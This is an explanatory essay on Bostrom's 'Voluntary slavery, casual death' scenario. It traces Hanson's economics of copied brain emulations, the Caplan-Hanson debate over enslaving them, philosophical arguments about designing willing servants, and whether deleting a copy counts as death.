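# Bostrom's "Voluntary slavery, casual death": copied digital workers in a competitive economy

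## What the scenario assumes and where it came from

"Voluntary slavery, casual death" is a section of a little over two pages in *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about what might happen once machines outthink people. In it, Bostrom asks what life would be like for digital copies of human minds in a competitive economy. A business trains one digital worker, saves its trained state, and runs as many copies as it needs to fill the day's orders. The copies work for little more than the cost of the computers they run on, perhaps gladly, because investors chose to copy people who would be happy to do so. The business deletes copies when demand drops or they tire, which frees the hardware, and many workers live for only one subjective day. Bostrom says this outcome can't be ruled out, but he doesn't forecast it.

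The section is on pages 167 to 169 of the first edition, in chapter 11, which covers multipolar scenarios. These are futures with advanced machine intelligence in which many powers compete and none controls the whole. The alternative is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level. Bostrom argues on page 159 that under a singleton almost everything depends on what that power wants. When many powers compete, their interactions also constrain the outcome, and economists and game theorists have tools for studying these interactions.

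Bostrom first considers what happens to humans. Once machines do nearly every job better and more cheaply, human wages fall, possibly below what a person needs to survive. People who own capital could still become enormously rich, because capital's share of world income, long about 30 percent, would approach 100 percent. This discussion treats the machines as capital, like looms or tractors. On page 167, Bostrom turns to how the machines themselves would fare.

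Bostrom thinks the question of the machines' welfare matters only if they are conscious or have moral status on some other ground, meaning that their interests count for their own sake. If so, he suggests, their welfare could even be the most important thing about the outcome, because there may be far more of them than of us. The argument needs each digital worker to matter somewhat, though not more than a human one, and it needs a very large population, which the economics is meant to explain.

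Bostrom took that economics largely from the American economist Robin Hanson, whom he credits on page 160 with pioneering this type of model. The first statement of it was *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), an essay for the magazine *Extropy*. Bostrom wrote a paper on competition and the future of human evolution in 2004, then *Superintelligence* in 2014. The fullest account is *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016). That book, which many readers now associate with the subject, came out two years after the section it seems to have inspired.

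### Brain emulation

An emulation is software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Hanson called it an "upload" in 1994 and later an "em". His 1994 essay describes how researchers might make one. They would first learn to model small units of the brain, such as synapses or cells, well enough to predict how each unit's state changes as its neighbours act on it. They would then take a real brain apart, record every unit with its state and connections, and run the whole model on a computer. They would not need to understand how the brain produces thought. Hanson compares this to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the language well can do without knowing why the program works.

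He grants that some people will doubt whether such a thing feels anything. It would act as if it did, which is enough for his purposes because an employer pays for behaviour. Bostrom's question also depends on whether it does feel anything.

Copying a person's outward behaviour is a different and easier task. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It could imitate the diarist's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. The report calls this a simulation. An emulation has to produce the behaviour through the same internal causes, so it would either have the memory or report that it did not.

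Nobody is close to doing this for a human brain, which has 86 billion neurons. The largest complete wiring map so far covers the 166,700 neurons of a male fruit fly's central nervous system and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). Wiring alone does not show how a brain runs, and as of 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues knew of no animal in which anyone had recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons at once. Researchers have since connected a fly's wiring map to a simulated body and steered the body left and right through the model neurons, according to 许's *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (2026). However, another team got a virtual fly to walk using a worm's wiring, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, so a virtual fly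 that walks is not necessarily running on an accurate model of a fly's brain. In May 2026 Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gave estimates of three to eight years for simulating the full brain of a fly or larval zebrafish, and a few decades for a human brain.

### The Malthusian condition

In a Malthusian condition, population grows until the typical income barely covers the cost of staying alive. Bostrom holds on page 163 that most people lived roughly like this for most of history. When a plague or war reduced the population, the survivors ate better and raised more children, and the population grew until the improvement was gone. Output has grown faster than population only since the Industrial Revolution.

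He doubts that the reprieve is permanent, because groups that keep having many children become a growing share of the population. This takes generations among biological humans, but emulations could double their numbers in minutes and would soon fill all the available hardware (page 165). An emulation must pay for hardware and energy to stay alive, so a subsistence wage covers little more than that.

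A commenter on *Superintelligence 17*, a 2015 reading-group summary of the first part of the chapter, argues that the economy could not outgrow the population of copied workers forever, even by expanding into space. The volume within reach grows at most as the cube of time, $t^3$, while a population that doubles every $d$ years grows as $2^{t/d}$, which eventually overtakes any cube. The argument doesn't establish how long the economy might stay ahead before then.

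### The contract lawyer

The ability to double does not lower wages by itself, because copying also requires consent and funding. Hanson examines both requirements using the example of an emulated contract lawyer.

Hanson imagines a digital worker who has no feelings either way about there being more people like her, and someone offers to fund a copy of her. She would keep her job, spouse and possessions, and the copy would start from scratch. Hanson thinks she might plausibly agree if she expected the copy to find life worth living. She might expect this if the copy's wages, plus interest on any starting wealth, covered some minimum standard of living.

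The copy need not start with any wealth. If lawyers earn well above her minimum, the copy can borrow the price of its own computer and body and repay the loan from its wages. The lender could be the original lawyer or anyone else who expects a return. Her savings therefore don't limit the number of copies.

In an invented example, contract lawyers earn 100 a year, she considers 20 enough to live on, and loan repayments come to 10. She will agree to be copied as long as the wage stays above 30, and each copy, having her mind, will reason the same way. As the supply of lawyers grows, the wage falls to 80, then to 50, and the copying stops somewhere near 30. Even if every other emulated lawyer finds copying repugnant or refuses to work for less than 70, the wage still falls, because her copies take the work.

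The argument depends on copying. In an ordinary market, a person who will work for very little can fill only one job, so everyone else's pay hardly changes, but if she can be copied, she can fill every job. Hanson concludes that the wage falls to near the lowest that any one such lawyer will accept. Many of the original lawyers lose their jobs even though the profession has grown, and a large fraction of those who remain are copies of a single person.

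He requires enough willing lawyers that they cannot conspire to keep their pay high, and he expects some families of copies to try something similar by deciding centrally how many copies to make. He also lists things that would slow the fall in wages. Early emulations lack ordinary bodies, new workers take time to learn a job from colleagues, and a crowd of near-identical minds may do badly in trades that depend on originality. Contract law is a convenient example partly because standardised workers may be an advantage there. In a trade that no emulation has yet learned, the same logic applies after a delay, since investors can also lend money for training if the wage will repay it.

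Hanson distinguishes two points at which wages might stop falling. They might stop at a limit of values, where hardly any capable emulation thinks another copy worth making at the going rate. Or they might fall further, to a limit of subsistence, where any further cut would reduce the worker's productivity so much that she could not afford even the poorer life. He concedes that few people today whose emulations would be productive would work for subsistence wages. He still expects wages to approach that level, because copying favours whoever will accept the least. The poverty in the scenario therefore depends on a claim about the range of human character as well as about markets.

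### The wage rule

The 1994 essay contains no formula. Hanson gave one in words later, in an interview while he was writing his book, io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*. In symbols, the wage for a type of job falls to

$$w = H + \frac{T}{N} + P$$

where $H$ is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one emulation, $T$ is the cost of training an emulation for the job, $N$ is the number of trained copies, and $P$ is whatever extra payoff it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for that type of job. The competitor matters because a sole supplier could charge far more than cost.

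To show how the parts behave, this example uses invented values of 1,000 for $H$, 50,000 for $T$ and 200 for $P$, all counted over one copy's working life.

| Copies sharing the training ($N$) | Training cost per copy ($T/N$) | Wage ($w$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 51,200 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 6,200 |
| 100 | 500 | 1,700 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 1,205 |

Raising and training a human professional is very expensive, and must be repeated for every new worker. For copied digital workers, these costs nearly disappear from the wage. That leaves the hardware cost $H$, which falls if computers get cheaper, and the inducement $P$. Hanson expects the resulting wage to be far below what a biological human needs to survive.

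*The Age of Em* assumes cheap emulations and uses standard results from economics, physics and the social sciences to work out what society would follow, including its cities and politics. Hanson estimates that almost all wages fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of renting hardware and its supporting utilities, once 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds are available. With the invented figures above, eighteen copies are enough to bring the wage under four times the hardware cost. "Subsistence" is a loose description of this range, because a worker at the top has three-quarters of her pay left after running costs, while one at the bottom has nothing.

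### Regulation, property and rival powers

Bostrom also assumes little regulation, strong protection of property rights, and a moderately rapid arrival of inexpensive digital minds (p. 160). The scenario is multipolar, so no singleton governs the market.

Each of these assumptions affects the outcome. A legal cap on copying would stop the lawyer's wage from falling. A minimum wage might too, though Hanson thinks employers would evade it by using hidden copies. Without secure property rights, lenders could not count on repayment and would not fund the copies.

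Property also protects some people from the general poverty. In a simple model on page 165, Bostrom imagines communities that start with different amounts of wealth and set their own reproduction policies. A community whose population grows more slowly than its capital gets richer per head, while one that reproduces without limit sinks to subsistence, whatever it started with. Redistribution from the first to the second would bring everyone closer to the same poverty, so transfers alone would not cure the Malthusian condition in this model.

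In the chapter's first note (p. 286), Bostrom writes that he chose this type of scenario because it is "the one easiest to analyze with the toolkit of standard economic theory", not because it is the most likely or desirable. Hanson also gives ease of analysis as a reason for assuming low regulation. But he holds the assumption more strongly than Bostrom, since he predicts that places that welcomed emulations would outgrow the cautious ones and soon dominate the world. *Superintelligence 17* describes Hanson as perhaps the loudest proponent of the view that multipolar outcomes are more likely.

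Hanson assumed that emulations would arrive well before human-level artificial intelligence. He told io9 that at the rate of progress he saw, AI would need another two to four centuries to match people in most areas. AI has since progressed much faster than that, while the Allen Institute estimates that human emulation is still decades away. Bostrom's section depends less on emulations arriving first. He starts with them because they are the easiest case to imagine (page 168), and he expects artificial minds of other designs to overtake them soon afterward (page 169). The wage argument also applies to any software that can do a person's job and that its owner can copy. But it is much harder to judge whether such software would have welfare if it is not derived from a human brain.

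## Would it matter whether the workers are slaves or free?

Bostrom asks whether the working minds are slaves, owned as capital, or free workers who earn wages. He gives two reasons to doubt that the answer matters (p. 167).

Neither a free worker on a subsistence wage nor a slave has any money left over. The free worker spends his whole wage on necessities. The slave earns nothing, but his owner has to buy the same necessities to keep him working.

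Bostrom's second reason covers the case where free workers earn more than subsistence, perhaps because regulation favours them. Investors decide which workers to create, and the most profitable are those who willingly work for subsistence pay. Investors could get them by copying workers who are already compliant. With enough selection, and perhaps some changes to the code, they might get workers who would choose to give any surplus back to their owner or employer, even if they had full legal rights. Bostrom calls such workers "voluntary slaves".

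The figures in the following ledger are invented. Every worker does the same job and costs 1,000 a year to run. The legal minimum wage, where there is one, is 1,500.

| | Owned worker | Free worker at subsistence | Free worker on the minimum wage who donates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage | 0 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Running costs paid by the owner | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Running costs paid by the worker | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
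| Donation to the employer | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| Left for the worker to spend | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Net cost to the owner or employer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A worker who kept the extra 500 would cost her employer 1,500, so an investor would rather copy one who donated it. The minimum wage would then raise workers' nominal pay without making them richer.

### Could investors find such workers?

Bostrom expects some readers to object that it would be hard to build a machine that wants to do whatever job it gets and give away its wages, and that emulations in particular might have ordinary human desires. He replies on page 168 that the scenario takes place after advanced machine intelligence arrives, when engineers have "presumably" perfected ways of choosing what a machine wants. For emulations, investors could get quite far just by choosing among existing human characters. He adds that new minds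 would enter a stable society of other law-abiding superintelligent agents, which might make them easier to control.

He assumes a lot with that "presumably". On page 166 he considers how humans would fare if they completely failed to solve the control problem, the problem of getting a superintelligent machine to do what its makers intend. In that case investors could not count on designing willing workers. The reply is more convincing for emulations, because selecting willing workers requires only a suitable volunteer.

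A commenter on *Superintelligence 18*, the 2015 reading-group post about these pages, thought the idea of selecting people who would donate everything to an employer was fanciful and not very relevant. The commenter argued that in a competitive low-wage economy, it matters only whether people will make new copies knowing that the copies will earn low wages. If many people would, investors would not need to be very selective.

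Another commenter replied that investors could find people who would agree to be copied with almost no assurances about what happened to the copy, most obviously egoists who don't identify with their copies. In the resulting low-wage economy, some workers facing starvation would also agree to extensive changes to their minds in return for little more than a promise not to leave them in abject pain. The commenter asked why, if investors could get consent to that, it would be fanciful to select for eagerness to donate. The reply was that workers near subsistence don't have much to donate, so nobody need bother selecting for it.

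That is true at subsistence wages, but Bostrom introduced the donors to deal with higher wages. At the top of the wage range Hanson expects, a worker could give away three-quarters of her pay, so an investor would have good reason to look for someone who would.

### What the ledger leaves out

Hanson's blog post *The Future of Slavery* (2016) treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as three separate property rights. When someone else owns all three, the person is a slave. Bostrom's point concerns only income, so it shows at most that the right to a subsistence worker's income is worth little. Her owner could still hurt her or dictate how she spends every minute.

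Hanson describes four ways of dividing up these rights:

- Under full control, the owner directs the work and uses pain or the threat of it to force compliance. Rowing a galley and picking cotton are his examples.
- Under mixed control, the worker decides many details, rarely suffers pain, and keeps some income or status. This was more common for domestic slaves and in complex jobs.
- Under a debt arrangement, the worker owes a loan or a share of her earnings but mostly chooses her own job and home.
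- Under ransom, the owner sells the rights back to the worker and her associates, often in exchange for a debt.

Free people often accept mixed control for a while when they take an ordinary job. Hanson thinks the main difference between them and slaves is how easily they can change jobs. Being able to change jobs matters even to someone with no savings, because she can leave a cruel employer for a kinder one at the same wage.

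An emulation could also stop working and remain in existence by running more slowly, an option that poor humans don't have and that an owner could forbid. Hanson estimates that the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed. A worker who costs 1,000 a year at full speed would cost about 1 at a thousandth of that speed, so less than half a day's pay would cover a calendar year. She would experience only about nine hours of that year, so slowing down would not extend the life she experiences.

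Ownership would also determine who controls copying. The contract lawyer in Hanson's 1994 example could refuse to let anyone copy her. An owner could make a million copies of her and own them too. Hanson expects emulations who can veto copies to feel a stronger ownership of their existence, and he expects most to fear that someone will steal their minds and torture or enslave them.

Some philosophers would object to ownership even if the owner never used his power. Philip Pettit defines freedom as the absence of domination, a view that Beaumont (2019), in *Mill and Pettit on Freedom, Domination, and Freedom-as-Domination*, compares with John Stuart Mill's. A well-treated slave is still unfree on Pettit's definition, because her good treatment depends on her owner's goodwill.

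Bostrom could answer that these rights would be useless to a voluntary slave, because she would never want to quit or refuse to be copied. That holds only if selection is nearly perfect and workers never change their minds. If one copy in a thousand came to hate the job, a workforce of a billion would include a million people who could leave only if they were legally free.

### Would slavery pay?

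Hanson, by contrast, concludes that the same low wages remove most of the profit from owning slaves. If a free worker will do a job for barely more than her running costs, owning her saves almost nothing. A reader of his post gave the example that if emulations earn 0.1 percent more than subsistence, an owner who spends that 0.1 percent on monitoring them gains nothing from owning them.

This conclusion is weaker at the top of Hanson's wage range. The owner of a worker with running costs of 1,000 and a market wage of 4,000 could keep 3,000 a year, minus the cost of training and guarding her. The conclusion also assumes that slaves produce no more than free workers.

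The economist Bryan Caplan disputed that assumption in his June 2016 Econlib review of *The Age of Em*. He asked why investors would not copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics who serve an employer without complaint. He also asked why owners would not motivate them with hunger, pain and the threat of sudden death. Hanson argued in the book that employers in advanced industries almost never use pain today, so it probably doesn't work well. Caplan answered that employers avoid it because their workers would quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists could not quit, and in Caplan's view their fear of execution was a powerful motivator.

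Hanson replied that he had never ruled out slavery among emulations, but saw no good reason to expect it for most of them. In his reading of the research, threats of pain help only with the most routine and physical work. He thought the best comparison for emulations was the few hundred most productive people alive, whom nobody motivates with torture. In his second post, Caplan objected that this research covers people who are free to quit. He granted that Soviet and Nazi camp labourers usually produced little, but said the camps existed mainly to crush enemies. His best evidence is the bomb project, which he admits is one example. It also doesn't separate the effect of fear from that of the scientists' other reasons for working hard.

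In July, after Hanson had gone through the literature on slavery and found no support for him, Caplan set out his case in five steps:

1. Most humans would not see emulations as human, so their legal systems wouldn't either.
2. Humans would at first control which brains to copy and the circumstances in which the copies wake up. Without moral or legal barriers, self-interest would guide them, and slavery would be an available option.
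3. Those barriers aside, the only selfish reason not to enslave workers is poor information about their ability, especially when an owner can select docile personalities.
4. Copying supplies the information. An owner can make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death incentives and see what they achieve, then threaten every other copy with horrible pain unless it does as well.
5. Human control would probably last. Treating emulations better would cost more and more as the economy grew, and docile workers are unlikely to organise a rebellion.

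He concluded that a large majority of emulations would probably be slaves in effect, with little human personality.

The fourth step depends on Caplan's explanation of why past slave owners often offered rewards as well as punishments. An owner who doesn't know what each slave can do will set some quotas too high and punish people who can't meet them. If he executes everyone below the 90th percentile of output, for example, he kills 90 percent of his workforce. An owner of copies would know what they could do and could set the quota at that level.

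Caplan doesn't find this future terrible, because he doubts that emulations would be conscious. If he is right, they would feel no pain, while humans would become extremely rich. Threats could still change how the emulations behave, but the emulations would not experience the suffering that worries Bostrom.

Hanson reports that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common. He puts them at about 10 percent of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South, and at about 0.3 percent of people today. His figure for the South is too low, since slaves made up about a third of the population of the slave states in 1860, but that is still a minority. Either way, these shares are weak evidence against Caplan, because no past owner could test a worker by copying him.

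Hanson's argument from the type of work is better. He accepts that full control was probably productive on plantations and would suit some emulation jobs, and that a single enslaved emulation could supply copies for all of them. But he expects most emulation jobs to be complex, and in complex jobs a resentful worker can do a lot of damage. Mixed control or debt would work better there, and neither requires slavery. He also found no evidence that employers or slave buyers cared much about docility. Buyers in the American South paid more for artisan skills and for a guarantee that the slave was not sick or likely to run away.

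Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's July post, added that test copies reveal a worker's ability only if the tasks stay fairly uniform. Supervision would also be difficult. If emulations ran a thousand times faster than humans, about three years would pass for them between a human owner's daily checks. The owner could appoint emulated overseers, but McCluskey expects them to sympathise with the workers. Caplan's case is therefore strongest for routine jobs, where Hanson already concedes part of it.

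Legal status would matter a great deal to a worker in Caplan's scenario. She might have as much spending money as a free worker, but she would work under threat of torture. Bostrom's doubt that legal status would matter is more plausible if the workers want the job, because their owners would then have little reason to threaten them.

### Does consent count if someone arranged it?

Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that the law should not enforce a contract in which someone sells himself into slavery. We usually leave people's voluntary choices alone out of respect for their liberty, but this choice gives up all their later liberty. His argument applies to the owned worker in the ledger, even if she signed eagerly, but not to the free worker who donates 500 a year, since she can stop donating.

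The philosopher Steve Petersen defends creating minds that want to serve. In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) considers artificial people designed from scratch to enjoy work that humans dislike, such as laundry. He agrees that slavery is wrong, but he thinks it requires work against one's will, so by his definition Bostrom's voluntary slaves would not be slaves. If one of these artificial people reasoned its way out of wanting to do laundry, forcing it to continue would be slavery.

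Petersen challenges his critics to explain what is wrong with creating the launderer. If the designer had made a sculptor instead, the sculptor would have been a different person, and the launderer would never have existed. The designer has only added a contented life to the world. Petersen argues that if this were wrong because better lives are possible, the world would also get a little worse each time a dolphin was born.

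In *Designing People to Serve* (2011), Petersen answers the worry that people designed to serve would not be free. He argues that if natural selection, over hundreds of millions of years, had given humans a much stronger inborn desire to do art or science, we would not think them less free than we are. If a machine then built an exact molecular duplicate of one of them, he finds it hard to believe that the duplicate would be less free just because someone designed it. He thinks the same holds for a desire to do laundry, but admits that he sometimes can't shake the feeling that the whole idea is "ethically fishy".

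Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that the origin of a desire does matter. He borrows an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is an industrious graduate student, while Beth is less industrious but thriving in her own way. The dean hypnotises Beth and turns her into Ann's psychological twin. Ann still seems autonomous (roughly, self-governing) and Beth doesn't, although their minds are now much the same. Petersen could reply that the dean overrode desires Beth already had, whereas a person designed from scratch has no earlier desires to override.

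Bales therefore needs a further argument for minds that someone builds to serve. He makes the case as favourable to their makers as he can by supposing that the servants are happy, free to leave, and about as sophisticated as humans, but want only to serve. Such a servant wants to vacuum because a human wants a clean room, and all its other desires depend on human desires in the same way. Bales compares it to Thomas Hill's example of a wife who chooses her clothes and guests entirely to please her husband. Bales thinks both lack self-respect because neither responds properly to their own value. He also reports Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza's argument that a servant who would give up its existence to satisfy a trivial human desire has failed to recognise that it matters as much as a human does.

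Bales responds to Petersen's challenge by arguing that an act can be wrong even if it leaves nobody worse off. His example, from Gregory Kavka, is a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery. This seems wrong even if the child would rather live as a slave than not exist. Bales concludes that there are strong moral reasons against creating willing servants, though other considerations could outweigh them. He concedes that his argument relies on disputed theories of autonomy, and that he may be projecting human needs onto minds that don't share them.

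Even if Bales is right, it doesn't follow that the law should forbid creating such servants. Chomanski argues that criminal law should allow people to create them even if doing so is immoral, except perhaps when the servants are extremely servile. A worker selected to hand back her wages might fall under that exception.

### Selecting a mind and altering one

Petersen and Bales both focus on minds built from scratch. An emulation starts as a copy of a human who already has a character, so their arguments apply to it less directly.

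Suppose an investor copies a contract lawyer because she loves her work. Her desires came from her own life, and many of them probably have nothing to do with contracts. Bales accepts that a mind with a wide enough range of desires can serve others to some extent without losing its autonomy, so his objection to dependent desires hardly applies to her. His objection to making usefulness the core of why someone exists applies better, since the investor made this copy only because she would be useful. Petersen sees no problem with people who choose service from among many possible ends. But the lawyer's choice means less if she agreed to the copying while facing starvation, as the commenter in the reading group imagined.

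Altering a mind until it is willing to serve is harder to defend. Petersen thinks it is uncontroversially wrong to give an existing person servile desires that she would have opposed, and Beth's case supports him. Bales sets brainwashing aside as a separate issue. Neither settles whether the alteration is wrong when a person agrees to it because she is desperate.

Bostrom's "some modification to the code" could fall on either side of Petersen's distinction. Suppose an investor edits a stored copy of the lawyer before running it, so that it wakes up wanting to donate its wages. If the edited copy is still the lawyer, the investor has altered an existing person, but if it is someone new, the investor has arguably designed a willing servant, which Petersen would permit. Petersen leaves open how much a person can change before becoming someone else. Hanson assumes that engineers could make only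 limited changes to an emulation, and it is hard to argue that a copy with a small edit is someone new.

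## When is deleting a copy a death?

Raising and training a human worker takes fifteen to thirty years, while a business can start another copy of a digital worker as easily as it loads a program into memory. Digital lives would therefore be easy to replace, Bostrom writes on page 168, and employers would end copies often, many perhaps after one subjective day (a day as the copy experiences it).

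Most of his reasons concern cost. When demand falls, an idle copy takes up hardware that a busy one could use. A tired copy needs sleep, and erasing it and loading a rested one may be cheaper than running it while it sleeps. When trainers produce a better template (the stored emulation from which a business makes its working copies), copies of the old one become obsolete. Employers might also keep runs short in sensitive jobs for security.

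### What a night's sleep costs

Suppose an hour of running an emulation costs the same whether it is working or asleep. An emulation that works $h$ hours in every 24 then needs $24/h$ hours of hardware time for each hour of work, which is 2 hours for a 12-hour working day and 3 for an 8-hour one. A copy that runs only while it works needs 1 hour, so skipping rest cuts the cost of labour to a half or a third.

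Hanson gives a matching figure in *The Age of Em*. "Spur" is his term for a copy made at the start of a workday and ended or retired by the end of it, and he estimates that spurs save a factor of two or three. He expects them to do most of the economy's work, often in tasks that take a subjective hour. Where wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a firm that lets its workers sleep can't compete with one that doesn't, unless the workers who sleep learn something worth the extra cost.

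The saving could be larger, because people's productivity varies through the day. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagines an employer who regularly saves a worker's state and starts a copy from her most productive moment whenever a short task comes in. He thinks this might increase output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

A firm with 1,000 posts that replaces the worker in each post with a fresh copy once a day deletes 365,000 copies a year. If it used a fresh copy for every hour of a 12-hour day, it would delete about 4.4 million. Those figures assume human speed, but Hanson expects a typical working emulation to run a thousand times faster. At that speed, replacing each worker once per subjective day means a million deletions per calendar day, roughly six times the number of humans who now die each day worldwide. Yet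 the firm never has more than 1,000 workers at once, and they work the same hours as 1,000 workers who are never replaced. Whether the firm is causing a catastrophe or its workers are only losing some memories depends on whether these deletions are deaths.

### Who gets to remember

The practice is less suited to jobs that depend on remembering earlier work. Bostrom points out that it would be hard to write a book if you started each morning with no memory of what you had written before. But a trained shop assistant or customer service agent may need to remember new information for only twenty minutes.

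Shulman describes a way around part of this limit. A copy learns what the job requires, the employer saves its state again, and new copies start from that state to do short pieces of the work. Copies of an author who knew her outline could each draft a chapter, though someone would still need to remember enough to join the chapters.

Resetting also stops a worker from improving at the job. Bostrom therefore expects employers to put some emulations on a learning track, where they run continuously for years, sleep included, with coaches and performance evaluators. The best become templates for millions of fresh copies a day, so even a small improvement in one of them is worth a lot of money. He doesn't say what happens to trainees who fall short. In Shulman's version, the employer tries different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies, builds the next generation from those that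 perform best, and deletes the rest. A failed trainee may have years of experience that no other copy shares, so she loses far more when deleted than a shop assistant who started work this morning.

Bostrom's typical short-lived worker wakes up rested and eager to start. He remembers graduating at the top of his class after years of training, then a holiday, a good night's sleep, a rousing speech and some stirring music. A million other copies may remember the same holiday. He knows that he will end that evening, but this doesn't trouble him much, because employers would not have selected him if it did.

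### The partygoer

Bostrom isn't sure what to call these endings. In a note on page 288 he worries that "kill" may suggest more brutality than is warranted and that "end" may be too euphemistic. Part of the difficulty is that two events usually happen together when a human dies, and an emulation can undergo either without the other:

- Someone stops running the process. If the stop is temporary, it may matter no more than sleep. If it is permanent, Bostrom compares it to a permanent coma.
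- Someone erases the stored information from which the process could start again.

In another note on the same page, Bostrom suggests that some emulations might identify with their clan, the set of all copies and variations derived from the same template, and care little about any one copy. (Hanson's clans are wider and include every copy of the same original human.) An emulation that thinks this way might not regard its own ending as a death if other members of the clan survive. Bostrom compares it to someone who goes to a party knowing that she will wake up with no memory of the night before.

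The comparison goes back to Hanson's 1994 essay, which applied it to financial risk. Hanson imagined copies made for ventures that would probably fail. If the venture failed, the copy would run out of money and face eviction from its brain and body. Many people would turn down such a venture because they dread that kind of death. Others would think it not much worse than getting too drunk to remember a party, because "they" would lose only their experiences since the last copying. He expected evolution to favour the second attitude, because those who held it would take more of the profitable risks.

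By *The Age of Em*, this attitude has become ordinary. Emulations see a "spur", a copy that ends after a short task, as a part of themselves that they choose not to remember. Some make spurs because what a spur learns is lost when it ends. If you want to convince me of something but your reasons are secret, we can each put a spur into a sealed "safe". Your spur explains everything to mine, and only one bit of information comes out, which is whether my spur agreed. Your reasons stay secret only if nobody lets the spurs out.

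Hanson expects members of a clan to share finances and legal liability and to trust each other more than identical twins do. But in 1994 he argued that twins who grow up together differ more than twins who grow up apart, and that a member of a million-copy family would try even harder to be different. The earlier argument is in tension with his expectation that copies would be close, although a copy with one day to live has little time to develop a separate character.

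Shulman explains why competition would favour clan loyalty. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations who are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. Such a group can delete and replace its members freely, while workers who care about their own survival would rather escape. At subsistence wages, even a modest productivity advantage lets the group outbid other workers for hardware, until those workers can't afford the hardware they need to run.

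Members of a superorganism can accept deletion without believing that they survive it. Shulman suggests that a soldier who would give her life for her country might do it a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects and commitments. He also describes a war in which an attacking power would destroy its enemy but lose 90 percent of its own inhabitants. That would be a disaster for ordinary people, but for a superorganism that could soon replace the dead, it would be no worse than routine deletion. The partygoer's attitude toward deletion, which some readers may find reassuring, also makes this war acceptable.

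### Four ways to end

Whether the partygoer is a good comparison depends on what makes survival matter. Shulman quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who held that what matters is a relation between mental states, whether or not the earlier and later person are strictly identical. Two states are psychologically connected when they are directly linked, such as by a memory of an experience or an intention later carried out. They are continuous when overlapping chains of strong connectedness join them. Parfit required the links to have the right sort of cause, but he accepted almost any cause, including a copying machine.

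Another approach is the deprivation view, on which death is bad for someone because she loses the good things she would otherwise have had. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, trace this view to a 1970 essay by Thomas Nagel. They add that death could be much worse for an emulation than for a typical human, since a digital mind might otherwise have lived indefinitely.

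**A worker reset overnight.** At closing time the firm erases today's copy, and tomorrow it starts another from the state it saved this morning, so the new copy remembers nothing of today. In Shulman's terms the two are siblings, copied from a common ancestor. This is a little worse than the party, because the partygoer wakes up with the same brain, which the evening may have changed in ways they can't recall. But the loss of memory is small. Hanson expects most emulations to be at least 50 subjective years old, so the worker loses about one day in 18,000.

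The partygoer comparison counts only what the copy has experienced since the last save. She has much more to lose on the deprivation view, which counts what she might still have experienced. The partygoer forgets one night and then gets on with her life, but tomorrow's copy will be deleted tomorrow evening, and each later copy will also last only a day. If the copies are all the same person, she lives badly, because she can never finish anything that takes longer than a day, but she doesn't die each evening. If they are different people, each dies after one day, even though by Hanson's estimate she could have stayed competitive for a subjective century or more.

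A defender of the firm could reply that she had no such future to lose, because nobody would pay to run her. But she could slow down instead, as a free worker might, and Hanson expects the cost of running her to fall in proportion to her speed, down to about a millionth of human speed. If the firm of 1,000 human-speed workers retired each day's copies to a thousandth of that speed, a year's retirees would cost as much to run as 365 workers, and within three years the retirees would cost more than the workers. At a millionth of human speed, a year's retirees would cost about a third as much as one worker. Each would experience only half a minute per calendar year, but this would keep them running in case hardware became cheaper.

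A copy may be deleted while its original keeps running. Parfit considered a similar case, in which a scanner sends a replica of a man to Mars but damages the original man's heart, so that he will die within days. Parfit argued that the dying man's prospect is nearly as good as ordinary survival, because the replica will carry on his life. The philosopher David Chalmers raised an opposing worry in a 2010 paper on the singularity. If a scan leaves the original unharmed, the upload seems to be a second person, and it's unclear why killing the original would make the upload the same person as the original.

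*Eigenism* (2026), an essay on ethics for humans and AI, treats the loss as a matter of degree. Little is lost if a copy is deleted just after it splits off, because it holds hardly any unique information yet, and the loss grows as the copy accumulates its own history. That seems right about the spur's past, but it doesn't address her future. If you make a copy to do your accounts, expecting to take the evening off, you may find that you are the copy who has to do them. You chose this and may stand by the choice, but the person who will "choose not to remember" the work is the original, not you.

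If a template is archived and never run again, all its information survives, so nothing is lost if preserved information is what matters. On the deprivation view, however, the archived mind has no more future than a dead one. Alexander and Simon (2026) argue in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that suspending an AI system does not destroy it if its weights (the learned numbers that define it) and current state are kept. Digital systems already pause between clock ticks, and an off-switch only makes the pause longer. But their proposal is for temporary suspension with safety reviews. When someone stops an emulation, the stored file is the same whether she will wake tomorrow or never, so whether she was asleep or in Bostrom's permanent coma depends on what other people do later.

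If a template is erased and no other copy exists, both of the events that make up a human death have happened, and it's hard to see why this should count as anything less. If close relatives of the template survive, the continuity view counts as lost only what the template had learned since it split from them. Hanson accepts this distinction. He thinks losing every copy of a trained emulation might be a great loss, while losing a copy made a few hours ago would usually be a small one.

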